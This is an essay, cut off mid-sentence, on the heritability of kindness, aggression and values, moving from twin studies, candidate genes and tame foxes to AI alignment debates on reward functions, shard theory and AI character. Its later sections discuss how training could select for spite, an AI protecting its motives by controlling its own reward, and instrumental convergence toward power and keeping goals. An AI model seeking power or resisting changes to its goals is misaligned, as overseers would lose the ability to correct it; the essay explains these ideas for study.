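Direct searches for non-additive effects have been inconclusive. Gusev thinks complex traits show minimal dominance, the kind of non-additive effect in which two copies of a variant don't have twice the effect of one. Byrnes replies that most searches have looked at traits like height, and that the interactions may be too small to find. For example, if 1,000 variants affect how much people seek thrills and another 1,000 affect how fragile their bones are, the two sets produce a million tiny interactions in the risk of sports injuries. The title finding of *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* is at least a hint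 of dominance. Homozygosity means having two identical copies of a variant, and if effects were purely additive, it should not push a trait in any particular direction.

### Asking someone else

Questionnaires may also distort the resemblance between relatives. Self-ratings reflect people's habits of judgment as well as their personality. Nivard suggests that identical twins may describe themselves as similar for reasons unrelated to genes, which would inflate twin estimates of heritability. Fraternal twins may exaggerate their differences, which would make gene interactions seem more important than they are.

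In *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction Are Higher*, Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues addressed this with Estonian data on ordinary relatives. The 2,258 participants rated themselves, and someone who knew them rated them too. The researchers correlated one relative's self-rating with an informant's rating of the other relative, so no one person's habits of judgment affected both ratings. To correct for imperfect agreement between raters, they divided the result by the correlation between self-ratings and informants' ratings of the same person. For agreeableness, the correlation between parents and children was 0.10 and the correlation between ratings of the same person was 0.44, so the corrected correlation was 0.10 / 0.44 = 0.23.

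The personality traits of parents and children, and of siblings, correlated at about 0.20 on average, a third higher than in typical studies. Heritability was about 40 percent, compared with 26 percent in studies that use only self-reports. Because Mõttus and colleagues did not use twins, this is strong evidence against the idea that most of the heritability of personality is an artifact of twin studies. Some gap between family and twin estimates remains, since twin estimates also rise when researchers combine several raters. The estimates for single traits are also imprecise. For agreeableness, the corrected correlation between siblings was only 0.09.

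The team also had self-reports from 32,004 relatives, including answers to individual statements about revenge, helping and cruelty. Assuming that the shared home had no effect, the heritability was 0.21 for getting back at people who insult you, 0.15 for loving to help others and 0.08 for enjoying hurting others, compared with an average of 0.19 across all statements. The 0.08 is a poor estimate of the heritability of sadism, because single answers are noisy and few people will admit to enjoying cruelty, but there seems to be no better one.

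More distant relatives provide a weak test of Byrnes's explanation. Second-degree relatives, such as grandparents and grandchildren, should be half as alike as parents and children if gene effects add up, and less than half as alike if genes interact. Among women in the large sample, the average correlation was 0.16 for parents and children, 0.14 for siblings and 0.07 for second-degree relatives. With a sibling correlation of 0.15, an additive model predicts about 0.075 for second-degree relatives, and the model with A = 0.15 and D = 0.30 predicts about 0.056. The result fits the additive model slightly better, but the difference is within the margin of error.

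### If the true genetic share is half the twin figure

Recent evidence supports Byrnes on height, where better DNA data have recovered much of the missing heritability. It supports Gusev on schooling, where the twin figure depends heavily on assumptions about the home. They still disagree about why identical twins have such similar personalities. A tenfold overestimate of heritability is hard to reconcile with the Estonian results, but a twofold one is possible for some traits.

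It matters which explanation is right. If genes interact, a person born with different genes would differ as much as twin studies suggest, though the differences would be harder to predict from their parents or their DNA. If identical twins are alike for reasons other than genes, genes account for less of the total variation than twin studies suggest.

If the heritability of generosity were really 0.20 instead of 0.40, genes one standard deviation above average in whatever promotes generosity would raise a person's score by 0.45 of a standard deviation instead of 0.63. That is still noticeable, so people's motives would still depend partly on which genes they happened to get. The finding that identical twins raised together often differ would also hold, because E is calculated from their correlation alone. So would the finding that ordinary homes have only a weak lasting influence on personality,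 since the evidence for it comes largely from adoptive siblings.

The heritability figures are too uncertain to rank motives by. Twin studies estimate heritability at 0.58 for caring about everyone's welfare and 0.42 for accepting harm as a means to it, but if either estimate could be off by half, we can't conclude that the first is more heritable.

The claim that genes matter more than upbringing would also fail for some political attitudes. In the Norwegian study of authoritarianism, the estimates were A = 0.32 and C = 0.30. If half of that A is really due to identical twins having more similar surroundings, then A is 0.16, *x* is 0.08 and C is 0.38, more than twice A. Authoritarianism would be no less contingent, but it would depend more on upbringing and less on genes.

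## Does heritable mean fixed, and do a few genes control motivation?

Even an exact heritability figure would not show how hard a trait is to change. If generosity were 90 percent heritable, new circumstances could still make everyone more generous. High heritability also does not mean that a trait depends on a few powerful genes that someone could select or edit to make people kinder.

### Heritable traits that changed anyway

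*The heritability fallacy* (Moore and Shenk, 2016) describes a thought experiment by the biologist Richard Lewontin. A gardener plants a handful of genetically varied seeds in a tray where every plant gets the same light and plenty of nutrients, and another handful in a tray with the same light but too few nutrients. Within each tray only the genes differ, so the heritability of height is 100 percent. Yet the plants in the second tray are shorter on average, entirely because they got fewer nutrients.

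Something similar happened in Japan. The average height of 17-year-old boys rose by 9.0 cm between 1950 and 2000, according to school records that Kagawa, Tahara and colleagues (2011) analyzed in *Secular changes in growth among Japanese children over 100 years (1900-2000)*. Some of this was recovery from the war, but boys in 1950 were only 0.7 cm shorter than in 1939. A population's genes can't change enough in fifty years to explain the rise. Diet is a more likely cause, and *Fifty years of child height and weight in Japan and South Korea* mentions a shift from rice toward dairy products as one possibility.

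Height seems to have stayed highly heritable as people grew taller. In *Genetic and environmental influences on adult human height across birth cohorts* (2016), Jelenkovic, Hur and colleagues pooled data on 143,390 twin pairs from 20 countries. Among East Asian men, average height rose from 164.8 cm for those born in the 1940s to 173.1 cm for those born from 1980 to 1994. The heritability estimates for the two groups were 0.83 and 0.88. The East Asian samples were small and came from several countries, so the true figure for the older men could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.97. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *How much variation in human behavior* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021), suggests that height was probably much less heritable in Japan just after the war, because some children ate far better than others. The twin data can't rule that out for Japan, but heritability showed no clear trend in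 the worldwide sample as average height increased.

Surroundings can matter a lot even when they account for little of the variance. Suppose that height has a heritability of 0.80, which leaves 0.20 of the variance for everything else. Surroundings one standard deviation better than average then add √0.20, or about 0.45, of a standard deviation to a person's height. The East Asian men's gain of 8.3 cm was about 1.26 standard deviations, so it would have required surroundings 1.26 / 0.45 = 2.8 standard deviations better than the old average. Only about one man in 400 in the older generation would have grown up in surroundings that good, though they were ordinary for the younger generation.

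Phenylketonuria is a genetic disorder with an effective treatment. Children who inherit two faulty copies of a particular gene can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins, so it builds up and damages their brains. On an ordinary diet they usually become severely intellectually disabled, while other children eating the same food do not, so the difference is almost entirely genetic. But affected children who start a low-phenylalanine diet soon after birth usually develop normal or nearly normal intelligence. Researchers found this treatment by working out how the damage happens, and they couldn't have learned from a heritability estimate whether such a treatment existed.

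Behavior that depends on people's motives can also change quickly. Pooled twin and adoption studies put the heritability of antisocial behavior at 0.41, yet the US homicide rate fell by more than half between 1991 and 2014, from 9.8 to 4.4 killings per 100,000 people a year. Historians estimate that the rate in western Europe fell from between roughly 20 and 40 in the late Middle Ages to about one today. Genetic change might conceivably have contributed over six centuries, but not over 23 years. These figures don't prove that people became less vengeful or cruel. Some people may want revenge as much as ever but act on it less because the police are likely to catch them, and more victims survive when doctors can treat their wounds.

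High heritability does suggest that the environmental differences already present in a population do little to make its members differ. If callousness is highly heritable among British children, parents who copy what other British parents already do will probably not change it much. That is useful to know, so Moore and Shenk go too far in calling heritability estimates almost useless. But like estimates of the shared environment, they can't show what would happen if parents did something no family has tried, and something untried could be the most effective way to make people kinder.

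### The search for genes for kindness and aggression

If a few genes controlled how kind or aggressive people are, they would be obvious targets for anyone trying to change those traits. From about 1990 to 2010, researchers looked for such genes mainly with candidate-gene studies. They picked a gene that seemed biologically relevant and checked whether people with different variants of it behaved differently.

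Oxytocin is a hormone that affects bonding and maternal care in rodents, so it seemed likely to help explain kindness in people. The gene for the receptor through which it acts on cells varies between people. Israel, Lerer and colleagues (2009), in *The Oxytocin Receptor (OXTR) Contributes to Prosocial Fund Allocations*, had 203 people play the dictator game. Three variants of the gene were associated with how much players gave away, and one of these associations appeared again among 98 other players.

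Apicella, Cesarini and colleagues (2010), in *No Association between Oxytocin Receptor (OXTR) Gene Polymorphisms*, then tested nine variants, including that one, in 684 Swedish twins who played the dictator game and the trust game. None of the 36 tests in their main analysis reached the usual 5 percent threshold, although about two should have by chance alone. The Swedes gave to a charity for homeless people, not to another player as in the earlier experiment, but a gene with a strong influence on generosity should affect both kinds of giving.

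Research on vasopressin, a closely related hormone, had similar problems. For *AVPR1A Variant Associated with Preschoolers' Lower Altruistic Behavior* (2011), Avinun, Israel and colleagues gave three-and-a-half-year-old Israeli twins six charts of stickers each and asked whether they wanted to give any to a child they didn't know. Children with one variant of the vasopressin receptor gene were only a quarter as likely as the others to give away more than one chart. But only 16 of the 98 children in this comparison gave that many, and an earlier study of adults, by some of the same researchers, had included this variant in a group associated with giving *more*. Avinun and colleagues suggested that the variant's effect changes with age, and thought it "highly unlikely" that their result was due to chance. But the claim that a gene influences altruism is almost impossible to disprove if results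 in opposite directions both count as support.

The best-known candidate gene for aggression was *MAOA*, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and related chemical messengers in the brain. *Systematic meta-analyses and field synopsis of genetic association studies of violence* (Vassos, Collier and Fazel, 2013) reviewed 185 studies of 31 genes, covering more than 60,000 people. Half of the studies reported an association with aggression, but when Vassos and colleagues pooled the results for each variant tested in at least three samples, they found no significant association for any variant, including the one in *MAOA*. If the *MAOA* variant raised men's odds of violence by 20 percent, the pooled data would have had a better than 95 percent chance of detecting it. A few associations appeared in subgroups, as we would expect by chance with so many tests.

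One claim about *MAOA* has held up better. In 2002, Caspi and colleagues reported that childhood maltreatment predicted later antisocial behavior in males with a less active variant of the gene. *Gene–environment interaction of monoamine oxidase A in relation to antisocial behaviour* notes that replication attempts had mixed results, but that meta-analyses in 2006 and 2014 supported the claim in males. Vassos and colleagues did not test for such interactions. The claim may be right, but detecting an interaction takes an even larger sample than detecting a simple association, and *Genetics of child aggression, a systematic review* finds that many candidate-gene studies in this area had fewer than 500 participants. If the claim is right, the variant's effect still depends on how adults treat the child.

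Candidate-gene studies have generally failed because they were too small to detect the tiny effects of individual variants. Half of the studies that Vassos and colleagues reviewed had 317 participants or fewer. If a variant accounts for 0.01 percent of the variance in aggressiveness, a study with 317 participants has about a 5.4 percent chance of finding a significant association, compared with 5 percent for a variant that has no effect. Nearly all the positive results from studies like this would be flukes. Charney, in *Is This the "Golden Age" of Behavioral Genetics?*, quotes the psychiatric geneticist Matthew Keller, who asked how researchers could have spent 20 years and hundreds of millions of dollars studying "pure noise".

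### Thousands of tiny effects

Genome-wide association studies don't require researchers to guess which genes matter. But because these studies test so many variants, researchers accept an association only if its p-value is below 0.00000005. At that threshold, a study needs roughly 400,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a variant that accounts for 0.01 percent of the variance in a trait.

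The history of personality research fits this calculation fairly well. *Personality Genomics* reports that a 2010 study of the Big Five traits in 4,000 Italians found no variants that met the threshold, and that the first studies to pool tens of thousands of people found none either. Studies began to find variants once samples passed 100,000 people. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* reports the first three confirmed locations in the genome for agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, along with 208 for neuroticism. Many thousands of variants probably affect personality, and some researchers expect almost every variant in the genome to eventually show some association with it.

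Charney thinks that genome-wide studies are repeating the mistakes of the candidate-gene era. Six large analyses of intelligence identified 1,906 variants between them, but only 11 percent of these appeared in more than one analysis, and none appeared in all six. This low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because when thousands of variants have effects just below what a study can reliably detect, each study will detect a different few by luck. People also inherit neighboring variants together, so two studies can report different variants for the same underlying effect. Charney's criticism is a good reason to be cautious about any single variant, but it doesn't support the idea that a few genes have large effects, because the same studies would easily have detected such effects.

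A simplified model shows how little a single variant would matter. Suppose that kindness has a heritability of 0.40 and depends on 10,000 variants with equal effects, each of which comes in a kinder and a less kind version that are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each, or 20,000 copies in all. If swapping one copy for the kinder version raises kindness by *a* standard deviations, each copy contributes *a*²/4 to the variance, so:

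20,000 × *a*² / 4 = 0.40

*a* = 0.009

Nobody would notice a change of 0.009 of a standard deviation, but many such changes add up, so someone born with different genes could be much kinder. In this model, about 95 percent of people have between 9,860 and 10,140 of the kinder copies, and that narrow range produces all the genetic differences in kindness among them.

### When a gene breaks

In rare cases, a change to one gene or a small group of genes transforms behavior. In 1993, Brunner and colleagues described a large Dutch family in which some of the men were impulsively aggressive. *Brunner syndrome caused by point mutation explained by multiscale simulation* lists arson, attempted rape and exhibitionism among their behavior. The affected men had mild intellectual disabilities and a mutation that left them with no working MAOA enzyme. *MAOA* is on the X chromosome, and men have only one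 X, so they had no second copy to compensate.

Without the enzyme, serotonin and related messengers build up. Male mice that lack the gene from conception have raised levels of these messengers while they develop, and they are aggressive. Doctors have long treated depressed adults with drugs that block the enzyme, but *Perinatal MAO Inhibition Produces Long-Lasting Impairment of Serotonin Function in Offspring* notes that these drugs are not known to cause impulsive aggression. These findings suggest that the excess causes harm while the brain is growing.

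Even a broken *MAOA* gene doesn't always make someone aggressive. In *Genotype-Driven Diagnosis Enables Targeted Pharmacological Treatment in Brunner Syndrome*, Gravagno, Bellini and colleagues (2026) describe a 24-year-old man with a mutation that disables the gene. He has a mild intellectual disability, phobias and night terrors, but no history of overt aggression. They also mention a mother and two sons with a faulty *MAOA* gene whose behavior improved when they took antidepressants and avoided foods containing tyramine, which the gene's enzyme normally helps break down. This is weak evidence because it comes from one family with no comparison group, but it suggests that aggression caused by a single mutation may be treatable.

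Williams syndrome makes people unusually friendly and affects about one in 7,500 to 10,000 births. It occurs when one of a person's two copies of chromosome 7 is missing a stretch of about 26 genes. According to *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, people with the syndrome are drawn to strangers, seek eye contact and respond less than others do to negative emotions. People with an extra copy of the same stretch tend to have the opposite social traits, and *The sociability spectrum* treats the two conditions as mirror images, so the number of working copies clearly affects social behavior.

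The mechanism is only partly known. Mice with a deletion in one of these genes, *Gtf2i*, are also unusually sociable. *Gtf2i* regulates the activity of other genes, which may explain how one deletion can have such broad effects. When researchers restored a neighboring gene, *Gtf2ird1*, in mice with the larger deletion, the mice stayed as sociable as before (*Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model shows Gtf2ird1‐mediated rescue*).

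These syndromes show that normal behavior depends on certain genes, but not that ordinary differences between people come from them. Most common variants slightly change how much of a protein the body makes or how well it works, while a mutation like the one in the Dutch family removes the protein. Mutations that drastic usually do other harm. People with Williams syndrome, for example, often have heart defects and intellectual disabilities. Natural selection keeps such harmful mutations rare, so they account for very little of the variation in a population. If the Williams deletion raised friendliness by two standard deviations and affected one person in 7,500, it would account for 2² / 7,500, or about 0.05 percent, of the variance.

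Both syndromes are also imperfect examples of changed motivation. The Dutch men may have had no more desire to hurt people than others do, but been worse at restraining their anger. Someone with Williams syndrome who hugs a stranger may be less wary of people but no more willing to make sacrifices for them.

### Breeding tame foxes

Selective breeding can change behavior without anyone knowing which genes are involved, so some AI researchers compare it with training a model. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that the experiment began with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, researchers bred only the foxes that greeted an experimenter with friendly whining and tail wagging, about 5 percent of the males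 and 20 percent of the females. They occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

*The domestication of the larynx* reports that Belyaev's team saw tail wagging, floppy ears, curly tails and white spots in its foxes within six generations. Foxes from the tame line are now eager for human contact, while those from a separate line bred for aggression are difficult to handle. Selecting wild-caught rats for tameness also changed their behavior.

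Heritability is useful for predicting this kind of change. The standard formula is:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the parents' average is above the population's. Why Evolution Is True gives the example of pigs whose length is 50 percent heritable. If a farmer breeds from pigs that are two feet longer than average, the selection differential is two feet, and the next generation should be one foot longer than average.

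For a trait that follows a bell curve, the top 5 percent of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20 percent of females average 1.40, so the parents' average is about 1.73. If tameness had a heritability of 0.30, it would rise by 0.30 × 1.73 = 0.52 standard deviations per generation, or about 3.1 in six generations. The average fox would then be tamer than about 99.9 percent of the original foxes.

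Such a large change is possible even if no single gene has much effect. Suppose that fox tameness depends on 10,000 equal variants, as kindness did in the earlier model. With a heritability of 0.30, replacing one copy of a less tame version with a tamer one adds about 0.008 standard deviations. A rise of 3.1 standard deviations therefore takes about 400 more tamer copies out of 20,000, which means each tamer version only has to go from 50 to 52 percent of copies. By breeding from friendly foxes, the researchers would have shifted all 10,000 variants at once without identifying any of them.

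Nobody knows how many variants affect tameness in foxes, but the genetic evidence is compatible with a large number. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* compared the tame and aggressive lines after more than 40 generations. Only 68 of 48,294 genetic markers differed significantly in frequency, and both lines still had plenty of genetic diversity. The number of genes that affect tameness could be smaller or larger than 68, because chance also changes frequencies in small populations and a study like this misses small effects.

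Critics have questioned where the foxes came from. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes that had beautiful fur and could reproduce in captivity. *Being a Dog* says this Canadian stock had already been selected for docility for more than 50 generations. If so, Belyaev continued a process that fur farmers had begun, rather than turning wild animals into tame ones in a few years.

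The physical changes are more controversial. Many biologists believe that in many species tameness brings floppy ears, white spots and similar traits, a pattern they call the domestication syndrome. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* summarizes a critique by Lord and colleagues, who pointed out that the founding foxes already had some of these traits and said they could find no species that met their formal criteria for the syndrome. Zeder replied that signs of the syndrome in farmed foxes can't be evidence against its existence.

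These criticisms barely weaken the finding about behavior. Tame and aggressive lines came to behave very differently under opposite selection, and the rats did not come from Canadian fur farms. Even if the domestication syndrome isn't real, selection could plausibly change other traits too, because selecting for one trait changes any others that depend on the same variants. If the dark traits had a common genetic core, for example, selection against callousness would reduce spite as well.

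Breeders can change a trait greatly by selecting among many animals over many generations, but selection can't make an individual fox tame, and human parents have nothing like it. Selection also favors whatever the test happens to measure. A fox may approach people because it likes them or because it isn't afraid of them, and Belyaev's test could favor both kinds. The offspring of tame-line foxes had less of the stress hormone cortisol than ordinary farm foxes, both before and after people caught and restrained them, according to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*.

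## What do AI researchers infer from human heritability?

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the heritability of human values refutes shard theory, an account of how people come to want things. Its developers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, hoped that understanding how people form motives would help researchers build AI with good ones. Pope replied that Belyaev's foxes fit the theory. He argued that if breeders could make foxes tame, foxes must differ genetically in what they find rewarding.

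### Do heritable values refute shard theory?

According to shard theory, people inherit a fairly simple reward function and learn their values from it. A reward here is a signal in the brain that makes a person more likely to repeat whatever led to it, and the reward function determines what sets off that signal, such as sweet food or a friend's smile. A toddler whose grandmother gives him cookies may come to love visiting her, even though he didn't inherit a love of grandmothers.

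Miller's argument was roughly this:

1. According to shard theory, people inherit only a few crude rewards, which are the same for everyone, and most of the brain's wiring starts out random.
2. If so, people's values should differ because of their families and cultures, and genes should matter less as people grow up.
3. In fact, the values that researchers can measure reliably are heritable, the shared home has little effect on many of them, and heritability often rises with age.
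4. Therefore shard theory is wrong about where values come from.

The third premise roughly matches the twin and adoption evidence, although the home has a lasting influence on some political attitudes. Pope rejected the first two. He saw no reason why everyone should inherit the same rewards, and he roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory is about how genes influence values, and he thought it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism but doesn't imply any particular heritability.

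It also doesn't imply that heritability should fall with age, because a reward function keeps affecting what people learn throughout their lives. Pope compared this to reinforcement learning, a way of training AI in which a program tries actions and an algorithm strengthens those that earn reward. The program acts at random at first, but its behavior depends more and more on its reward function during training. Byrnes, who joined the discussion, gave a human example. Alice is born with a reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but she never hears any during her sheltered childhood. She becomes an authoritarian only as an adult, after meeting people who hold such views.

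This explanation fits the late appearance of genetic influence on general conservatism. Authoritarianism is a worse example, because the German twin study did not find this pattern, although that study was a weak test.

Pope and Turner also argued that the genome can't directly make people afraid of death, because each person learns the concept of death and stores it in neurons that no gene could pick out in advance. Miller objected that by this reasoning the genome couldn't build a spine or a retina either, since it can't inspect the finished organ. But growing a spine doesn't require learning what a spine is. The problem Pope and Turner describe arises only when a built-in circuit has to connect to something learned, and genes could get around it by acting indirectly, for example through rewards.

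Byrnes added that humans have about 25,000 genes but roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells, so genes can't specify each connection separately. That alone doesn't show how much of what people value is learned, because a short set of instructions can produce a large, orderly structure.

Pope has the stronger argument about heritability. Genes could make people generous by encoding generosity itself or by making other people's pleasure rewarding, and identical twins could be equally alike in either case. For the same reason, heritability doesn't support shard theory either.

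### The reward function as a lever

Byrnes goes further than Pope and argues that learning from rewards explains why genes matter more than upbringing. The argument in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* runs as follows:

1. Throughout life, people settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting their innate reward function makes satisfying in their current surroundings.
2. Innate reward functions differ between people, partly for genetic reasons.
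3. Adults move, change jobs and meet new people, so they try many ways of living and drop childhood habits that don't suit them.
4. Therefore adult personality depends a lot on genes and little on how parents raised the child.

Byrnes allows exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias, which can last for life. He thinks these exceptions are uncommon, partly because adults change. For example, many Americans who grew up opposed to gay marriage later came to accept it.

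On this account, parents have little influence because they don't control what their child finds rewarding. In Byrnes's example, a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get that private reward 3,000 times a day, immediately after each thought. Parents can praise the child only a few times a day, sometimes after misbehavior they didn't notice, and the child may not enjoy the praise. Byrnes writes elsewhere that parents are part of the environment in which their children learn, rather than the ones training them.

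Byrnes applies this to a hypothetical AI that would learn as the brain does, by reinforcement learning throughout its life. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point" for such a system. One critic replied that a good reward function can't guarantee good motives, just as gene editing couldn't guarantee another Nelson Mandela. Byrnes agrees that an AI's goals would also depend on its surroundings. He accepts that an identical twin of Mandela who spent his whole life among the Yanomami, a people of the Amazon, would probably have had quite different goals. But he thinks no surroundings could make up for a bad enough reward function.

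The twin evidence only loosely supports the view that the reward function is the part of a mind that matters most, because genes can affect personality without changing what anyone finds rewarding. As a reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out, someone born small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and so may learn to be more anxious. Genes may also affect how quickly people learn.

### Chess programs raised as twins

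Byrnes uses an imaginary species of chess programs to explain how reward functions could make behavior heritable. Each is a version of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The programs differ only in their reward functions, which they inherit. One gets 1 point for checkmate. Another also gets 0.1 for each enemy piece on the right side of the board at the end. A third gets nothing for checkmate but 1 point for capturing the enemy queen. Each program becomes an adult after playing 40 million games against itself.

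Two fully trained chess programs with the same reward function will play very similarly. If one tends to lure out the enemy bishop in a certain position, so will the other, because both have learned that this earns reward. But programs with other reward functions may also lure out the bishop, for quite different reasons, and a slight change to a reward function may make the tactic useless. The tactic is therefore highly heritable, but almost none of its heritability is additive.

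A simpler version shows why. Suppose a reward function has two settings, each on in half of the programs, and a program lures out the bishop if and only if exactly one is on. Identical twins always match, so they correlate at 1. Fraternal twins correlate at 0.5 on each setting, so they correlate at only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the tactic. A researcher looking at one setting at a time would find no association, because the tactic appears in half of the programs with that setting on and half of those with it off.

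Byrnes offers this as an explanation for the missing heritability of personality, but it remains unproven. A critic doubted that luring out a bishop in one chess position is much like a personality trait, which affects behavior in thousands of situations. The critic also noted that if small changes to a reward function have such erratic effects, genes would have to specify the function very precisely for identical twins to be alike.

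Human identical twins are much less alike than the chess programs, even after correcting for measurement error. Either chance gives identical twins somewhat different reward functions, or people with the same reward function can settle into different lives.

If an AI's reward function worked as it does in the chess example, it could have a huge influence on the AI's behavior and still be a poor means of control, because developers might not be able to predict how changing the function would change the behavior.

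### What developers can do that parents can't

Byrnes grants that AI developers would have several advantages over parents. They write the reward function, and they could give themselves a button that delivers reward. If they learned to read an AI's thoughts, they could reward good intentions as well as good behavior. Byrnes thinks developers who did all this perfectly would eventually get an AI with the motives they wanted. Such an AI might protect those motives by controlling its own reward function, which human adults can't do.

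Pope and his coauthor Nora Belrose are more optimistic. They argue that developers effectively take the place of the innate reward system, because training directly adjusts the connections inside an AI. Developers can also run many controlled experiments. Byrnes answers that an AI that keeps learning will change as soon as it reads something new, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Belrose replies that developers can let the AI keep learning during the tests. That would help, but no set of tests can include everything the AI will encounter later.

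Nobody yet knows what reward function would produce good motives. Byrnes looks to human social instincts for ideas, and proposes that the brain has these four rewards among others:

| Reward | What it makes a person want | Should developers copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Friends to be happy | Yes |
| Approval | Friends to think well of them | Yes |
| Schadenfreude | Enemies to suffer | No |
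| Provocation | To pick fights with enemies | No |

Byrnes's proposal implies that developers could include sympathy, which makes another person's gains count as good, and leave out schadenfreude, which makes them count as bad. The proposal is a hypothesis about the brain, and twin studies can't yet help test it because none seems to have estimated the heritability of sadism.

Even the good rewards could lead to disaster. Byrnes suggests that an AI with only the sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. The approval reward should counteract this by making the AI respect what people want. But people who care about approval may behave well partly because they could get caught, and a far more powerful AI might not have to worry about that. Byrnes has wavered on how serious this problem is.

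### Is human kindness an accident?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. They are less interested in why some people are kinder than others than in why people are kind at all. Their argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book, is roughly this:

1. Human kindness grew out of particular features of our ancestors' brains and social lives.
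2. Natural selection could have solved the same problems in other ways.
3. An AI starts out with neither a humanlike brain nor that history.
4. Therefore nobody should expect AI to become kind by default.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is that people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on a toe. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict what others would do, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. Because this modeling wasn't fully separate from their own feelings, our ancestors felt some of the pain they imagined. An AI can't start out understanding people this way, because it has no toes and no brain like ours.

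They compare kindness to the blood in a human arm, which a robot arm doesn't need. Intelligent aliens might have evolved precise instincts about kinship, caring more about someone who shared 50 percent of their ancestry than about someone who shared 12.5 percent, and not at all about strangers. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, another supplement to the book, argues that AI is unlikely to feel a child's love for its makers, since even on Earth, almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young later care for their parents in only a few species.

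Yudkowsky and Soares think that culture made kindness even more contingent. In their reading of history, Christians' belief that all people were equal before God helped end most slavery, and without that belief people might not have come to value everyone equally.

Heritability can't settle whether they are right, because twin studies can't explain a motive that nearly everyone shares. The history of one species also can't show how often kindness would evolve again. But whatever the details of the story, if human kindness had causes that AI training lacks, anyone who expects a kind AI needs another reason to.

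In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks the concepts an AI learns early are more likely to shape what it wants. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harm early, during pretraining, when they learn to predict vast amounts of human text. Developers can try to attach an AI's motives to these concepts, though knowing what honesty means doesn't make anyone honest. Evolution couldn't have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept.

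Carlsmith still thinks AI motives may be quite alien, but argues that they could be safe anyway. An AI that pursued its own long-term goals as hard as it could would need almost exactly the right goals to be safe. An AI that followed instructions and refused to seize power could have much stranger motives, as long as it refused in every dangerous situation it actually met. Image-recognition systems, for example, make mistakes that no human would, but are still reliable enough to use. Even so, Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from AI smarter than people.

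### Could training select for spite?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict involving AI, considers how an AI might become actively malicious. Its report *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This covers both cruelty and vengefulness, the motives with a negative *w*. The report describes several ways in which training might produce it:

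- **Deterrence:** Others are more likely to give in to an agent that they believe will fight at any cost, so training may favor agents that really want to retaliate.
- **Competition:** If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can do well by harming its rivals.
- **Imitation:** An AI that learns from human examples may copy people who retaliate even when it does them no good.
- **Faulty generalization:** An AI may learn to harm others in a few situations where this is useful, and then do it elsewhere.

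Competition is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. Doing so lowers its own score to 9 but gives it a 2-point lead, so the move is a mistake if training rewards the agent's own score and a good one if training rewards its lead. Rewarding the lead is the same as setting *w* to −1. An agent trained this way might learn only to win the game, but it might also learn to enjoy other agents' losses.

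Human revenge may be an example of faulty generalization. It probably evolved as a deterrent, but the Center cites a 2019 review suggesting that people don't consciously think about deterrence when they take revenge, and may take it in ways that wouldn't deter anyone. Something similar could happen to AI agents that learn to threaten endless punishment. As long as the threat works, no agent has to carry it out, so training never penalizes excessive punishment.

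If the Center is right, developers could make spite less likely by judging agents on their own scores, replacing zero-sum games, and removing vengeful examples from the training data. Spite would then depend on fairly ordinary design choices. But the Center isn't confident that this would work, because nobody knows how well the motives an AI acquires early in training predict its final goals. It also thinks other AIs might exploit one that seemed less willing to fight, though it expects this effect to be small.

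### Does competition leave developers a choice?

Even if developers could choose an AI's motives, competition might force them all to choose the same ones. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* considers this objection to its view that developers should think hard about AI character, meaning an AI's stable tendencies, such as honesty, obedience and altruism. Forethought is a research organization that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go well. According to the objection, companies have to build what customers and governments want, and users can override much of an AI's character with their instructions. The market would then determine AI character, wherever each company started.

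Forethought accepts that these pressures narrow the options but argues that they still leave room for choice. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have noticeably different characters, and all have found users. When AI becomes very powerful, there may be only a few leading companies, or one with no close rival. Competition has little effect on how an AI behaves in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, because customers seldom see them. Early choices can also change what customers want. If people get used to AI that refuses to help with unethical plans, they may be horrified by one that helps.

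Competition may constrain motives even less than it constrains behavior. An AI that values honesty and one that is honest only because it expects people to check its work will earn a company the same money as long as people keep checking. But a company that is free to choose between these motives still needs to know how to produce the one it chooses.

### Would every capable agent seek power?

A stronger case for overdetermination comes from the logic of planning. Money, influence and staying in existence help with almost any long-term goal. An agent also has a reason to keep its present goals, because if they changed it would stop working toward them. Agents with very different goals therefore tend to seek the same means, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. If capable AIs will want power whatever their training taught them to value, that desire is overdetermined.

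A simple model shows both the strength of the argument and how it can fail. An agent will try to seize power if:

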